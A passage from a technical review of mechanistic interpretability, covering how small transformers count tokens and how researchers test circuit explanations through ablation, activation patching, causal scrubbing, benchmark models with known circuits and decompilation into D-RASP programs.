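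This is still relation-based counting, but the head is in effect counting the tokens that differ, so its result depends on sequence length. In the extreme case, a count of 5 among twelve tokens would give the same weight as a count of 3 among ten, because seven tokens differ in both. The hand-written RASP program does not have this weakness, but training a network only on ten-token sequences does not penalize it.

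The second network used softmax but no BOS token, with d = p = 32, and reached 99.47% accuracy. Its attention gave more weight to matching tokens. When Behrens and colleagues fed its feed-forward layer mixtures of three symbols, the answer depended strongly on the amount of the symbol in the residual connection and only weakly on the amounts of the other two, as expected of an inventory.

A third network, with linear mixing and softmax, gave similar results. It had 64 symbols, 128-entry embeddings and 128 hidden neurons, and reached 99.97% accuracy. Each position gave itself a weight of about 0.08 and every other position about 0.11, whereas in the construction each position gives itself twice the weight it gives any other. This difference does not prevent counting, because the coefficient of x still grows by the same amount with each extra copy.

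It is clear which strategy these networks use because their designs or sizes leave little choice. A network with a BOS token and 32 or more hidden neurons could use either strategy. Behrens and colleagues computed the singular values of the feed-forward layer's first matrix in such networks, which measure how strongly the matrix responds to inputs in different perpendicular directions. In designs that can only use an inventory, the values dropped visibly after the 32nd, as expected from a layer that detects 32 symbols. The drop was usually less marked in designs that can use either strategy. However, a few networks with softmax and BOS had the inventory pattern, so they may have learned an inventory or a combination of the two strategies.

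The singular values can't show whether a network relies mainly on the inventory or on the BOS direction. They describe what the first matrix responds to, and the output layer may not use all of it. A network could therefore hold a complete inventory and still take its answer mainly from the BOS direction. Behrens and colleagues leave open whether networks tend to use the inventory when they have room for it. For dot-product attention without softmax or BOS, the best accuracy fell from 100% to 99% when the hidden layer grew to 32 neurons.

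Behrens and colleagues write in the abstract of the 2025 version that inspection of trained models "closely confirms" that both strategies form during training. The artificial mixtures are good evidence about the feed-forward layer because they show how its output changes when its input changes. The evidence about the whole network comes more from constructions and inspection than from causal intervention. A more direct test would change the weight on BOS while the network runs and check whether the reported count changes to match. In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) similarly object that the work does not prove that trained models run the proposed programs.

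The networks also had an advantage that language models lack, since they reported each count at the position of the token being counted. A model that writes its answers one after another has to find which token to count next. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) describes a two-layer, one-head model that read 16 tokens from a 12-symbol alphabet and then wrote out their counts in order. Early in training, it almost always repeated the same output. After training, each output position in the first layer attended mostly to the corresponding input token. That would supply the token to count, but it doesn't show how the model then counts it.

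### How attention heads share the work

The networks Behrens and colleagues studied all had one attention head. In a model with several heads, each could do part of the task, or they could all do the same thing. Zsámboki and colleagues investigated this in a one-layer model with 16 heads and no feed-forward layer.

The task was binary majority with distractors, not the histogram task. The input was a BOS token, a shuffled string of 0s, 1s and 2s, and an equals sign. The model had to write 4 if there were more 1s than 0s and 5 otherwise, followed by an end-of-sequence token. The training strings had up to 100 each of 0s and 1s, while the test strings had 151 to 200 of each, so the model had to handle higher counts than it had seen in training.

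One attention head can do the counting alone. If it attends equally to 0s and 1s and ignores 2s, its output lies on the line between the value vector for 0 and the value vector for 1. The output is on the 1 side of the midpoint exactly when there are more 1s than 0s. The rest of the model only has to detect which side the output is on.

Zsámboki and colleagues measured each head's accuracy in two ways. For *learned accuracy*, they set the output of all other heads to zero and kept the model's own output layer. For *separation accuracy*, they replaced the output layer with a new linear boundary fitted to the head's output, to test whether the answer could be read from that output.

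About half of the heads had a separation accuracy above 98%, and about 40% were close to chance. But all but one head had a learned accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. Groups of three or four heads were enough for nearly perfect separation, whereas the model's own output layer needed all 16 for perfect accuracy. Many heads therefore contained the full answer, but the model didn't use any of them alone.

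Whether a head succeeded depended on how its attention weighted the symbols. Successful heads gave 0s and 1s roughly equal weight and gave each 2 less than a tenth of that. Some failed heads attended to 2s, which added noise. Others attended almost entirely to one of the two symbols that mattered. In one of these, a 0 got about 4,900 times the weight of a 1, so nearly all inputs produced the same output.

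To test this explanation, Zsámboki and colleagues edited a trained model's attention weights so that each head attended only to 0s and 1s, and varied the ratio between the two. Every head, including those that had failed, then separated the inputs almost perfectly as long as the ratio was between 0.1 and 10. This is causal evidence that the attention pattern determines whether a head's output contains the answer. The experiment measured separation accuracy, so it doesn't show how the complete model uses that output.

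Zsámboki and colleagues trace the odd behaviour of the output layer to the end-of-sequence token. Most heads contribute a constant push towards 4 or towards 5, which outweighs the information about the count when the head works alone. Across all heads these pushes balance out. They say the model needs the pushes to predict the end-of-sequence token correctly after it has answered. They conclude that the heads form a "pseudo-ensemble" in which each head solves the same counting problem, and the heads cooperate only to produce output in the right format.

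The evidence for duplication is strong, since many single heads contain the answer and pairs of heads seldom do much better than the stronger head alone. During training, the model's accuracy also correlated at 0.72 with the average separation accuracy of its heads, weighted by how much the output layer used each one. This is weaker evidence, because two quantities that both improve during training often correlate even when neither depends on the other.

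Training heads together didn't help either. With two-entry embeddings and one-dimensional heads, 1.7% of heads trained alone separated the test inputs perfectly, compared with 0.2% of heads trained in groups of 64. Larger embeddings helped a lot. With 32 entries, 17 of 100 heads trained alone were perfect, while with one entry none of 650 were, even though a hand-built solution of that size exists.

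Heads may tend to duplicate one another in binary majority because the task involves only one comparison, which leaves little work to divide among them. Counting several symbols gives heads more scope to specialise. Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), for example, is a public puzzle that invited people to work out a trained model's algorithm. The model reads ten tokens from a ten-symbol alphabet, a to j, and outputs how many different symbols occur. It has two layers of four heads each and no feed-forward layers.

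Averaging is an obstacle in the histogram task, but it helps here because a head that attends only to the symbol b produces the same output for one b as for five. A model needs this property to count each symbol once.

*Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, a solution that one participant posted, describes a division of the alphabet among the four heads of the second layer:

- **b** has its own head. It attends to b if b is present and to BOS if not, and the difference between the two outputs raises the answer by one.
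- **f** has another head, which works in a similar way but attends to d, g and h when f is absent.
- **a, d, g and h** share a third head. Each first-layer head attends to one of these symbols, and nearly every later position copies information from it. By the end of the sequence, one position holds a record of which of the four have occurred, and the third head reads it.
- **c, e, i and j** share the fourth head. The first layer writes their presence into the position that gives the answer, where each one weakens the query that the second layer uses. The fourth head then attends less to BOS, which otherwise pushes the answer towards low counts.

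Interventions also support this division. When the participant replaced a second-layer head's output with its average, accuracy fell to 0% on inputs that contained the head's symbols and stayed at 100% on inputs that didn't. The answer fell by roughly the number of different symbols the head handled. Forcing the third head to attend to the last position with a record kept accuracy at 100%, while forcing it to attend to the first such position reduced accuracy to 0.2%.

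The evidence is stronger for the division than for the details of the four mechanisms, and it comes from one person's analysis of one model. Nothing in the task singles out b or f, so another training run might well divide the alphabet differently. Heads can also combine without splitting the job by symbol. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) finds that in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, five first-layer heads together account for 93% of the variance in a character count, and 11 heads across two layers account for 97%.

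## How are explanations tested by intervention and ablation?

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides mechanistic interpretability methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene on it. To find out whether an answer depends on something inside the model, researchers have to intervene by changing that thing and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, five first-layer heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku may account for 93% of the variance in a character count, but that figure alone doesn't establish that later layers use their output.

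### Why attention maps and probes are not enough

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some quantity from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain the quantity, but the model may not use it. Suppose a head averages all the tokens in a binary string, and the rest of the model ignores the direction in which the head writes. A probe on the head's output would find the majority every time, yet deleting the head would not change the model's answers. Separation accuracy, which Zsámboki and colleagues measured for the heads of their majority model, has the same limitation. Probes can also succeed through correlation. If every string has ten tokens, a probe for the number of 0s will succeed even if the network represents only the number of 1s.

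Attention maps have a similar weakness. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that predict the next bracket in a string such as [()], where each closing bracket must match the last one still open. Earlier researchers had seen attention heads that focused on that open bracket, as a textbook algorithm would. Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer doesn't need this pattern. If its first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth, the main requirement on the second layer's attention is that the contributions of a matched pair cancel out. Many patterns meet this condition, including uniform attention, which reveals nothing about the brackets. The uniform model does need a start token, for the same reason that counting does.

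The researchers then trained two-layer, one-head models on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a nesting depth of up to four. All the models predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but their attention maps differed from one another almost as much as random maps do. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two models' maps on the same input was 2.20 with position codes and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for randomly generated maps. When the researchers fixed the first layer to a simple form, the difference fell to 0.24.

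Examining a single weight matrix can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues proved that pruning a large random transformer in two ways can give two models that share any chosen matrix but compute different functions. Their criticism applies to methods that examine one part in isolation, and they say it doesn't contradict work on whole circuits. Their own balance condition involves several parts together, and models trained with an extra penalty for imbalance did better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets.

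### Ablation

To ablate a component, researchers run the model as usual but replace that component's output with a value that carries no information about the input. They then measure how much the model's predictions get worse. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the new predictions with the model's original ones rather than with the correct answers, so a component that causes the model's mistakes also counts as important.

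The result of an ablation depends on the replacement value. For example, a histogram model might read a count c from the attention weight on BOS, which is 1/(1 + c). The model has labels from 1 to 10, and its inputs have counts of 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often.

| Ablation | What replaces the head's output | What the model in the example answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Always 10 |
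| Mean | The head's average output over many inputs | Always 2 |
| Resampling | The head's output on another, randomly chosen input | The other input's count |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the model's predictions least | Always the same label, with the scores that fit all four counts best |

Zero ablation sets the weight on BOS to zero, as a very large count would, so the model outputs its highest label and is never right. Mean ablation sets the weight to its average of 0.32, which is closest to the 0.33 that represents a count of 2, so the model is right a quarter of the time. Resampling gives the same accuracy. All three ablations remove the same information, but zero ablation also inserts a false count of ten.

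Replacing a component's output removes the information it carried and can also introduce misleading information. Li and Janson call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can conflict with information from other components and produce activations unlike any in training. To measure how much the model relied on the lost information, researchers need to minimize spoofing.

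Optimal ablation uses gradient descent to search for the constant replacement that gives the lowest average loss. No replacement that is independent of the input can do better, because a random one amounts to a mixture of constants, and its average loss can't be lower than that of the best constant.

They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model that had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11% of the loss from zero ablation, 18% of that from resampling and 33% of that from mean ablation. Most of the loss measured with the other methods therefore came from spoofing.

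Mean ablation and resampling both have defenders. In a majority model with balanced data, the average activation corresponds roughly to a tie, so mean ablation leaves the two answers about equally likely. Resampling produces a confident wrong answer about half the time. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) nevertheless calls resampling probably the most principled choice, because every replacement is an activation the network really produces.

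Researchers can also use counterfactual ablation, taking the replacement activations from a matched input that differs only in what matters for the task. In the Mary and John sentences, they swap the names for other names. This keeps the activations realistic, but each task needs its own matched inputs, and the replacement still contains some information about the original input.

If ablation changes the answers, the model depends on something in that component, but the test doesn't show what. If nothing changes, the component may still matter. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean ablation and resampling delete only information that varies across the chosen inputs. Suppose a model divides each token's share by the share of BOS to get a count, and every test string has ten tokens. The share of BOS is then always 1/11, so replacing it with its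 mean changes nothing, although the model uses it every time. Ablation may also change nothing because another component takes over.

### Activation patching

In activation patching, researchers run the model on a source input, save one internal activation, and insert it into a run on a base input. They then measure whether the model's answer moves towards its answer for the source input. Unlike ablation, patching can test what an activation represents, because different explanations predict different answers.

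In a hypothetical example, a one-layer model receives a binary string and outputs the majority bit at the last position. The majority explanation is that its attention head averages the tokens, counting each 1 as +1 and each 0 as −1, and the output layer checks the sign of the average. Two rival explanations are that the head copies the last token, or that the last token reaches the output through the residual connection and the head does nothing useful.

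For example, the source could be 1 1 0 1 0, which has more 1s and an average of +0.2, and the base could be 0 1 0 0 1, which has more 0s and an average of −0.2. Each string ends in its minority symbol. The experimenter copies the head's output at the last position from the source run into the base run.

| Explanation | Answer for the source | Answer for the base | Answer for the base after patching |
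|---|---|---|---|
| The head averages the tokens | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The head copies the last token | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The residual connection carries the last token | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the majority explanation predicts a change from 0 to 1. The experiment couldn't distinguish a head that averages from one that copies the last symbol if the source were 0 1 0 1 1 and the base were 1 0 1 0 0. Each string ends in its majority symbol, so both heads would change the answer from 0 to 1. A useful control is to patch from another string with more 0s, which should leave the answer at 0 if the majority explanation is right.

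A positive result shows that the head's output at that position determines the answer for these strings, but not that the output is an average, because a vector that encoded only "more 1s" would give the same result. To test for averaging, the experimenter could insert artificial vectors between −0.2 and +0.2 and check whether the answer switches near zero. Behrens and colleagues similarly fed artificial mixtures to the feed-forward layer of their histogram networks.

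Patching can also restore an activation instead of disturbing it. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt part of the input and then put back one original activation at a time. If the right answer returns, that activation carries enough information to restore the answer in the corrupted run. This doesn't show that the activation is necessary in the intact model.

The results of causal tracing also depend on how the input is corrupted. Li and Janson used the method to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. When they corrupted the subject's name with random noise, no group of five neighbouring attention layers restored more than 20.2% of the lost probability at the last token. When they replaced the name with an optimal constant, layers 30 to 34 restored 42.6%, and the average for groups centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0% to 1.7%, so the important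 layers stood out more clearly.

**Path patching** tests one route through the network. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for every later component, while path patching changes it for only one and leaves the original value in place for the others. In a majority model, for example, researchers could patch the head's output only where it enters the feed-forward layer. If the answer changes, the information travels by that route. Li and Janson ablate single connections in the same way, by replacing one input to one component.

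### Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing

Patching one activation tests one claim, but an explanation in the form of a program makes a claim about each of its variables. Interchange interventions, which Geiger and colleagues developed, test these claims systematically. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. Researchers first specify which activations in the network correspond to each variable in the program. They then copy a variable's value from a source run of the program into a base run, and do the same with the matching activations in the network. Finally, they compare the program's output with the network's.

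An intervention can distinguish two explanations that predict the same output on every ordinary string. Suppose someone proposes that a majority model stores the number of 1s and the number of 0s separately and then compares them. The base string 0 1 0 0 0 has four 0s, and the source string 1 1 0 1 0 has three 1s. If the experimenter copies only the number of 1s from the source into the base, the proposed program compares three 1s with four 0s and returns 0. But if the supposed "number of 1s" in the network is really the number of 1s minus the number of 0s, the copied value is +1 and the network returns 1.

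The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the program and the network give the same output after matching swaps. A score of 100% means that the chosen activations have the same effects as the program's variables on the tested pairs. Researchers usually have to sample these pairs because there are too many to test.

Even a perfect score doesn't rule out effects from the rest of the network. Gupta and colleagues trained networks until they reached 100% on this measure and found that components outside the proposed circuit, which the test had never intervened on, still affected the output.

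Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests whether a model can do without the information that an explanation treats as irrelevant. The explanation must state which features of the input each component depends on. Researchers replace each component's activation with one from a random input that shares those features, then repeat this for the components that feed into it, working back through the network. They measure how much of the model's performance remains.

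If the head's output in the majority model affects the answer only by indicating which symbol is more common, replacing it with the output from any string with the same majority should leave the answer unchanged. If researchers instead swap in the output from a string with the same last token, as the copying explanation would allow, a true majority model should often answer incorrectly.

A good score supports the claim that the details the explanation ignores don't matter on the tested inputs, but it doesn't show that everything the explanation includes is necessary. An explanation in which every component depends on the entire input would pass trivially, because each activation could only be replaced with itself. The test can still expose gaps in accepted explanations. According to *Tracr*, Chan and colleagues found that a well-known account of how small attention-only transformers learn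 from context needed modification.

### Models with known circuits

Trying these tests on networks whose algorithm is already known would make them easier to trust. The Tracr compiler produces such networks by translating RASP programs into weights. It computes which values each variable can take, gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, and builds an attention head or feed-forward layer for each operation.

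One of its examples computes the share of tokens so far that are x. For the input x a c x, the correct output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. A feed-forward layer writes a 1 wherever the token is x, and a head then averages these values over the current and earlier positions. Twelve of the residual stream's 14 entries encode the input, and the other two hold the results of these steps.

To count, Tracr compiles `selector_width` into a head that outputs the attention weight on BOS and a feed-forward layer that converts this weight into the count. The maximum input length is fixed, so only a limited number of weights can occur, and the layer can map each one to its count.

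Unlike trained networks, compiled ones have mostly zero weights, no layer normalisation, and variables that never share a direction. The Tracr team tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that squeezed the residual stream into fewer entries. The program for the share of x needed only 6 of its 14 entries. A compressed sorting model stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number instead of using a separate direction for each position, even though the training penalised differences in the layer outputs.

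For the InterpBench collection, Gupta and colleagues train ordinary transformers with three objectives at once. The network must give the right answers, match the known program under interchange interventions, and keep its answer when they swap activations outside the intended circuit. The collection has 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. One model in the collection performs the histogram task, with 100% accuracy and 99.9% interchange intervention accuracy. For the program that computes the share of x, Gupta and colleagues also compared weight distributions using KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The divergence from a normally trained model was 0.16 for the InterpBench model and 6.87 for the Tracr model.

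They compared five automatic circuit-search methods on 16 of the models, including the share-of-x model and one that labels tokens as rare, common or frequent.

- **ACDC** works backwards from the output, ablates one connection at a time and discards it if the output barely changes.
- **Edge attribution patching** uses gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once. A variant with integrated gradients makes the estimate more reliable.
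- **Subnetwork probing** trains a mask that keeps as few parts as possible. One version masks components and another masks connections.

Each method's score measures how well it ranks connections in the true circuit above other connections. ACDC did best overall, though another method was statistically indistinguishable from it.

| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
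|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing on components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing on connections | 0.54 | 0.028 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.099 |

The ranking may partly reflect how Gupta and colleagues made the models. They found unusually small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores, and small gradients could make methods that rely on them perform worse. ACDC also did worse than every other method except plain edge attribution patching on a model that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters. Each model runs only one small algorithm, so a method that fails on these models is unlikely to work on a language model, but success on them is much weaker evidence that it would work there. The Tracr team also treats tests on compiled networks as a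 "minimum bar".

### When ablation breaks a correct circuit

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. InterpBench allows this test on circuits known to be right or very nearly right. The model that labels tokens by frequency passed, with 94.9% accuracy after mean ablation. The share-of-x model's accuracy fell to 0% when answers had to be within 0.05 of the original, though about 84% were within 0.25.

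Ablating any single component outside that circuit had changed at most 9% of the answers. Small disturbances from many components evidently added up and pushed the activations out of their normal range. Gupta and colleagues add that the models with labels are affected less because their answer changes only if a different label gets the highest score. Match accuracy compares only a program's top answer with the model's, so it is also unaffected by score changes that leave the top answer the same.

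Zero ablation is especially risky. In the share-of-x model, zeroing one component outside the circuit changed up to 43% of the answers. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that researchers must keep more components to preserve performance when they use zero ablation. A circuit's size therefore depends partly on the test. Gupta and colleagues say their zero-ablation results could also mean that the InterpBench circuits are not entirely correct.

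Optimal ablation is one reply to this criticism. In Li and Janson's experiments on the Mary and John sentences, the best circuits with 1,000 connections had 32% lower loss under optimal ablation than under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling. However, the experimenter fits the constants to help the remaining components, which may then perform better than they do in the intact model. Huang and colleagues base the pruning step of their program extraction on Li and Janson's work.

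### Can more than one circuit pass?

More than one circuit in the same network can pass every test. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines this in feed-forward networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be tried. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and the neurons in each circuit could be interpreted in several ways.

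The researchers started with two algorithms for XOR, and both reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in the same network. Each algorithm also matched the network in several places. Interchange interventions can therefore rule out an explanation, but an explanation that passes may not be the only one.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a model that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the model perfectly, and so does one with only B. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because both have one component. But if the experimenter forces A to 1, the full model always outputs 1, while the circuit with only B still copies the input. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the circuit with both components matches the model under both interventions.

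Zsámboki and colleagues studied a majority model whose heads have this kind of duplication. A search for the smallest sufficient circuit could therefore keep a few heads, discard equally informative ones, and give a misleading picture of how the full model works.

Work on language models also suggests that a task can have more than one circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls non-uniqueness "strong" when two faithful circuits in a model share few connections. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that different sentence templates for the Mary and John task lead to systematically different circuits. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) objects that standard search methods assume one mechanism per task and cannot return more than one circuit.

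Circuits can also change with the performance measure and the cut-off for including a connection. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) avoids a cut-off by scoring each connection by how much its ablation hurts performance. It compares these scores across 64 kinds of addition problem in the language model Gemma 2 2B, varying each number from one to eight digits. The problems fell into about five groups with similar scores. Problems with the longer number first were in a different group from those with the longer number second, a difference that a single circuit for "addition" would have hidden. Swapping the two numbers could change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

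Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Researchers could accept any explanation that predicts the model's behaviour and lets them control it, or they could demand stricter criteria and several independent kinds of evidence. For counting models, the choice matters most when two explanations agree on the test inputs but not beyond them. For example, researchers can't tell from correct answers on ten-token strings whether a head counts matching or non-matching tokens, but they can by testing longer strings.

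## How is a program extracted from an ordinary trained transformer?

A circuit shows which connections a model needs, but it usually applies only to inputs of one length and one template. For example, when a model copies a string, the next token to copy could be anywhere in the input, so a circuit would link the output to every earlier position. A program can express all those links as one attention operation that works at any length. Huang and colleagues developed a method, which they call decompilation, for extracting such programs from ordinary trained transformers.

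Earlier decompilers worked on transformers that the Tracr compiler had produced from RASP code. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained another transformer to translate the weights back into code. On 1,000 new programs, this decompiler reproduced the code exactly for 26% and wrote code that computed the same function for 73%. But Thurnherr and Riesen list the difference between compiled and trained weights as an obstacle to practical use. Their decompiler also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it decompiled.

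Huang and colleagues algebraically rewrite the model's weights as a very long program that computes the same thing, without training a translator. They then shorten the program while checking that it still agrees with the model.

### The D-RASP language

The program is in D-RASP, which has two kinds of variable. An activation variable holds a vector at every position, and a selector holds a score for every pair of positions. Each program starts with two activation variables. The vector for `token` has a 1 in the entry for the token at that position and 0 everywhere else, and `pos` encodes the position in the same way. Four operations build everything else:

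- `select` takes a query variable q, a key variable k and a matrix A, and computes the score q(i)ᵀ A k(s) for positions i and s. A simpler version uses only the key.
- `aggregate` adds up one or more selectors, applies softmax over the current and earlier positions, and averages an activation variable with the resulting weights.
- `element_wise_op` applies a function to one or more variables at each position separately.
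- `project` multiplies a variable by a matrix to produce logits.

The program adds up all the logits. It then applies softmax, or a sigmoid function if several answers can be right at once.

If `aggregate` has no selectors, all positions get equal weight. After BOS 0 1 1 0 1, averaging `token` this way gives 1/6 for BOS, 2/6 for 0 and 3/6 for 1. In the original RASP, `select` can only return true or false, but D-RASP uses real-valued scores, so it can represent a trained attention head exactly.

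### Translating a one-layer model

Let E be the token embedding matrix, with one column per symbol, and P the position embedding matrix, with one column per position. The residual stream at position i starts as E·token(i) + P·pos(i). If Q and K are the head's query and key matrices, the attention score between positions i and s is:

score(i, s) = (E·token(i) + P·pos(i))ᵀ Qᵀ K (E·token(s) + P·pos(s))

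Multiplying this out gives four terms, each of which becomes a `select` operation. The token-only term has the matrix Eᵀ Qᵀ K E, whose entry in row x and column y is the score from a position holding x to a position holding y. This matrix has one row and one column per symbol, so a person can read it as a table, unlike the model's own vectors, which may have 256 entries with no obvious meaning.

Suppose a model embeds the symbol 0 as (1, 1) and the symbol 1 as (1, −1), and the only non-zero entry of QᵀK is a 2 in the lower right corner. To see what the head does, we also need the embedding matrix E. The entries of Eᵀ Qᵀ K E are 2 where the symbols are equal and −2 where they differ, so the head gives each token that matches the current one about 55 times the weight of a token that doesn't.

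The full translation of a model with one layer and one head has 13 lines. In this table, V is the head's value matrix and U is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits.

| Line | Operation | Matrix or function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `s1 = select(q=token, k=token)` | Eᵀ Qᵀ K E |
| 2 | `s2 = select(q=token, k=pos)` | Eᵀ Qᵀ K P |
| 3 | `s3 = select(q=pos, k=token)` | Pᵀ Qᵀ K E |
| 4 | `s4 = select(q=pos, k=pos)` | Pᵀ Qᵀ K P |
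| 5 | `a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=token)` | Softmax average |
| 6 | `a2 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=pos)` | Softmax average |
| 7 | `m = element_wise_op(token, pos, a1, a2)` | The feed-forward layer |
| 8 | `logits1 = project(token)` | U E |
| 9 | `logits2 = project(pos)` | U P |
| 10 | `logits3 = project(a1)` | U V E |
| 11 | `logits4 = project(a2)` | U V P |
| 12 | `logits5 = project(m)` | U |
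| 13 | `prediction = softmax(sum of all logits)` | Softmax |

The variable `a1` is a weighted histogram of the tokens the head attended to, and `a2` is the same for positions. The matrix U V E shows how attending to each symbol affects each possible answer.

Huang and colleagues prove that the same procedure works for any number of layers if layer normalisation is linear. The resulting program gives exactly the same outputs as the transformer. At every layer, the residual stream is also a linear combination of the program's variables.

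The catch is the program's length. Each head in a new layer makes an averaged copy of every existing variable, and each pair of existing variables needs its own selector in every head. With four heads per layer, and a separate feed-forward operation for each variable, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. The formula that Huang and colleagues give for the number of lines then yields:

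| Layers, with four heads each | Variables | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 56 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 165,616 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 16,201,616 |

These figures do not depend on the number of entries in the residual stream. Earlier translations of transformers into logic usually needed a separate formula for each entry, so wider models had longer translations.

### The layer normalisation assumption

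The expansion into four terms works only if the residual stream enters the attention head as a plain sum. Layer normalisation prevents this because it divides the vector by its standard deviation. Huang and colleagues assume that replacing this division with multiplication by a constant barely changes the model's outputs. Subtracting the mean is already linear, so the whole normalisation step becomes a matrix that they can merge into Q, K, V and the other weights.

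The constants that replace normalisation are learned during pruning, and the program is always compared with the original model, whose normalisation is intact. If constants can't replace a model's normalisation, the program's answers stop matching the model's and decompilation fails. This could happen with a model that uses normalisation to compute its answer, such as the small counting models of Shaffy and colleagues, where normalisation turns a count into an angle.

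### Pruning the program

Sixteen million lines are too many to write out and test, so the researchers prune in three rounds. Each round expands only the parts kept in the previous one.

**Components.** The first round works on connections between whole components, such as the connection from a first-layer head to the key input of a second-layer head. Every connection has a gate with a learned probability of staying open. If the gate is closed, a learned constant replaces the real signal, as in optimal ablation, but Huang and colleagues use the same constant at every position in the sequence. They train the gates and constants together to minimise:

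average KL(original model's output ‖ pruned model's output) + λ · (sum of the gates' probabilities)

The KL divergence measures how far the pruned model's probabilities are from the original ones. The second term is the expected number of connections, and λ is the penalty for each one. Roughly, pruning keeps a connection if removing it would raise the divergence by more than λ. An on-off gate has no useful gradient, so during training the researchers often mix the real signal and the constant in random proportions.

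A surviving connection can still carry several variables. For example, a first-layer head may pass on both an average of tokens and an average of positions. The second round puts a separate gate on each variable's path.

In this round, Huang and colleagues also try to split each feed-forward layer into a sum of smaller networks that each read one variable. The smaller networks are easier to interpret, but splitting only works if the variables contribute separately. One of their models recognises strings with an even number of a's by comparing its current position with the position of BOS. The position of BOS varies because training shifts the inputs by random offsets. Whether the distance between them is even depends on both positions together, so this layer couldn't be split. Such cases were rare, and 88% of the feed-forward operations in the final programs read a single variable.

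**Query-key products.** The third round prunes the selectors. In the one-layer example, lines 1 to 4 would each get a gate. Sometimes the query doesn't matter because the head gives certain keys more attention whatever the current token is, and the program then uses the key-only version of `select`.

The researchers repeat the pruning with different values of λ and choose the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90% on random inputs of up to 150 tokens. An input counts as a match only if the program and the model agree at every position where the model has to answer. For both a one-layer and a four-layer most-frequent model, pruning left three lines, down from 56 in one case and 16 million in the other.

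### Replacing matrices with readable operations

A three-line program can still contain a large table of numbers or an unexplained feed-forward layer, so Huang and colleagues try to replace the learned operations with simple ones, called primitives, from a library they compiled. For attention, the primitives include "attend to the same token", "attend to the previous position", "attend to every third position", "attend to BOS" and "attend equally to everything". A feed-forward layer can be replaced by an operation that leaves its input unchanged, exaggerates the differences between entries, or keeps only the largest entry.

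To test a feed-forward primitive, they apply it to 20,000 sampled inputs and fit a matrix that maps its outputs as closely as possible onto those of the original layer. They then insert the primitive into the program and measure the match accuracy again. If no primitive reaches 90%, they keep the original function and show its outputs for a range of sample inputs. They push the entries of any remaining matrices towards zero or other whole numbers as long as the program still agrees with the model.

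Primitives replaced 34% of the `select` operations, 30% of the `project` operations and 19% of the feed-forward operations, so a person still has to interpret most operations from heat maps or samples.

Average match accuracy rose from 93% after the first pruning round to 95% at the end, but the later steps made some programs less accurate. Match accuracy fell from 94% after pruning to 86% after the substitutions in a program that recites numbers in order, and from 92% to 80% in one that solves three interleaved majority problems. Huang and colleagues count both as successes because they apply the 90% criterion to the pruned program.

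### A counting program for brackets

One of the shortest programs comes from a one-layer, two-head model of bracket strings in which a opens a bracket, b closes it, and brackets nest at most four deep. At each position, the model must say which symbols could come next. The program has four lines:

1. Average `token` with equal weights to get the shares of BOS, a and b so far.
2. Apply the feed-forward function to these shares.
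3. Use the results directly as logits.
4. Apply a sigmoid to each logit to decide whether that symbol is allowed.

Judging by its samples, the second line compares counts. It allows a if the number of a's minus the number of b's is less than four times the number of BOS tokens, b if there are more a's than b's, and the end of the string if the two are equal. After BOS a a b a, BOS makes up 1/5 of the tokens, a 3/5 and b 1/5. The difference between a and b is 2/5, which is less than 4/5, so another a (an opening bracket) is allowed. The BOS token again serves as the unit for counting, so the comparison also works in longer strings.

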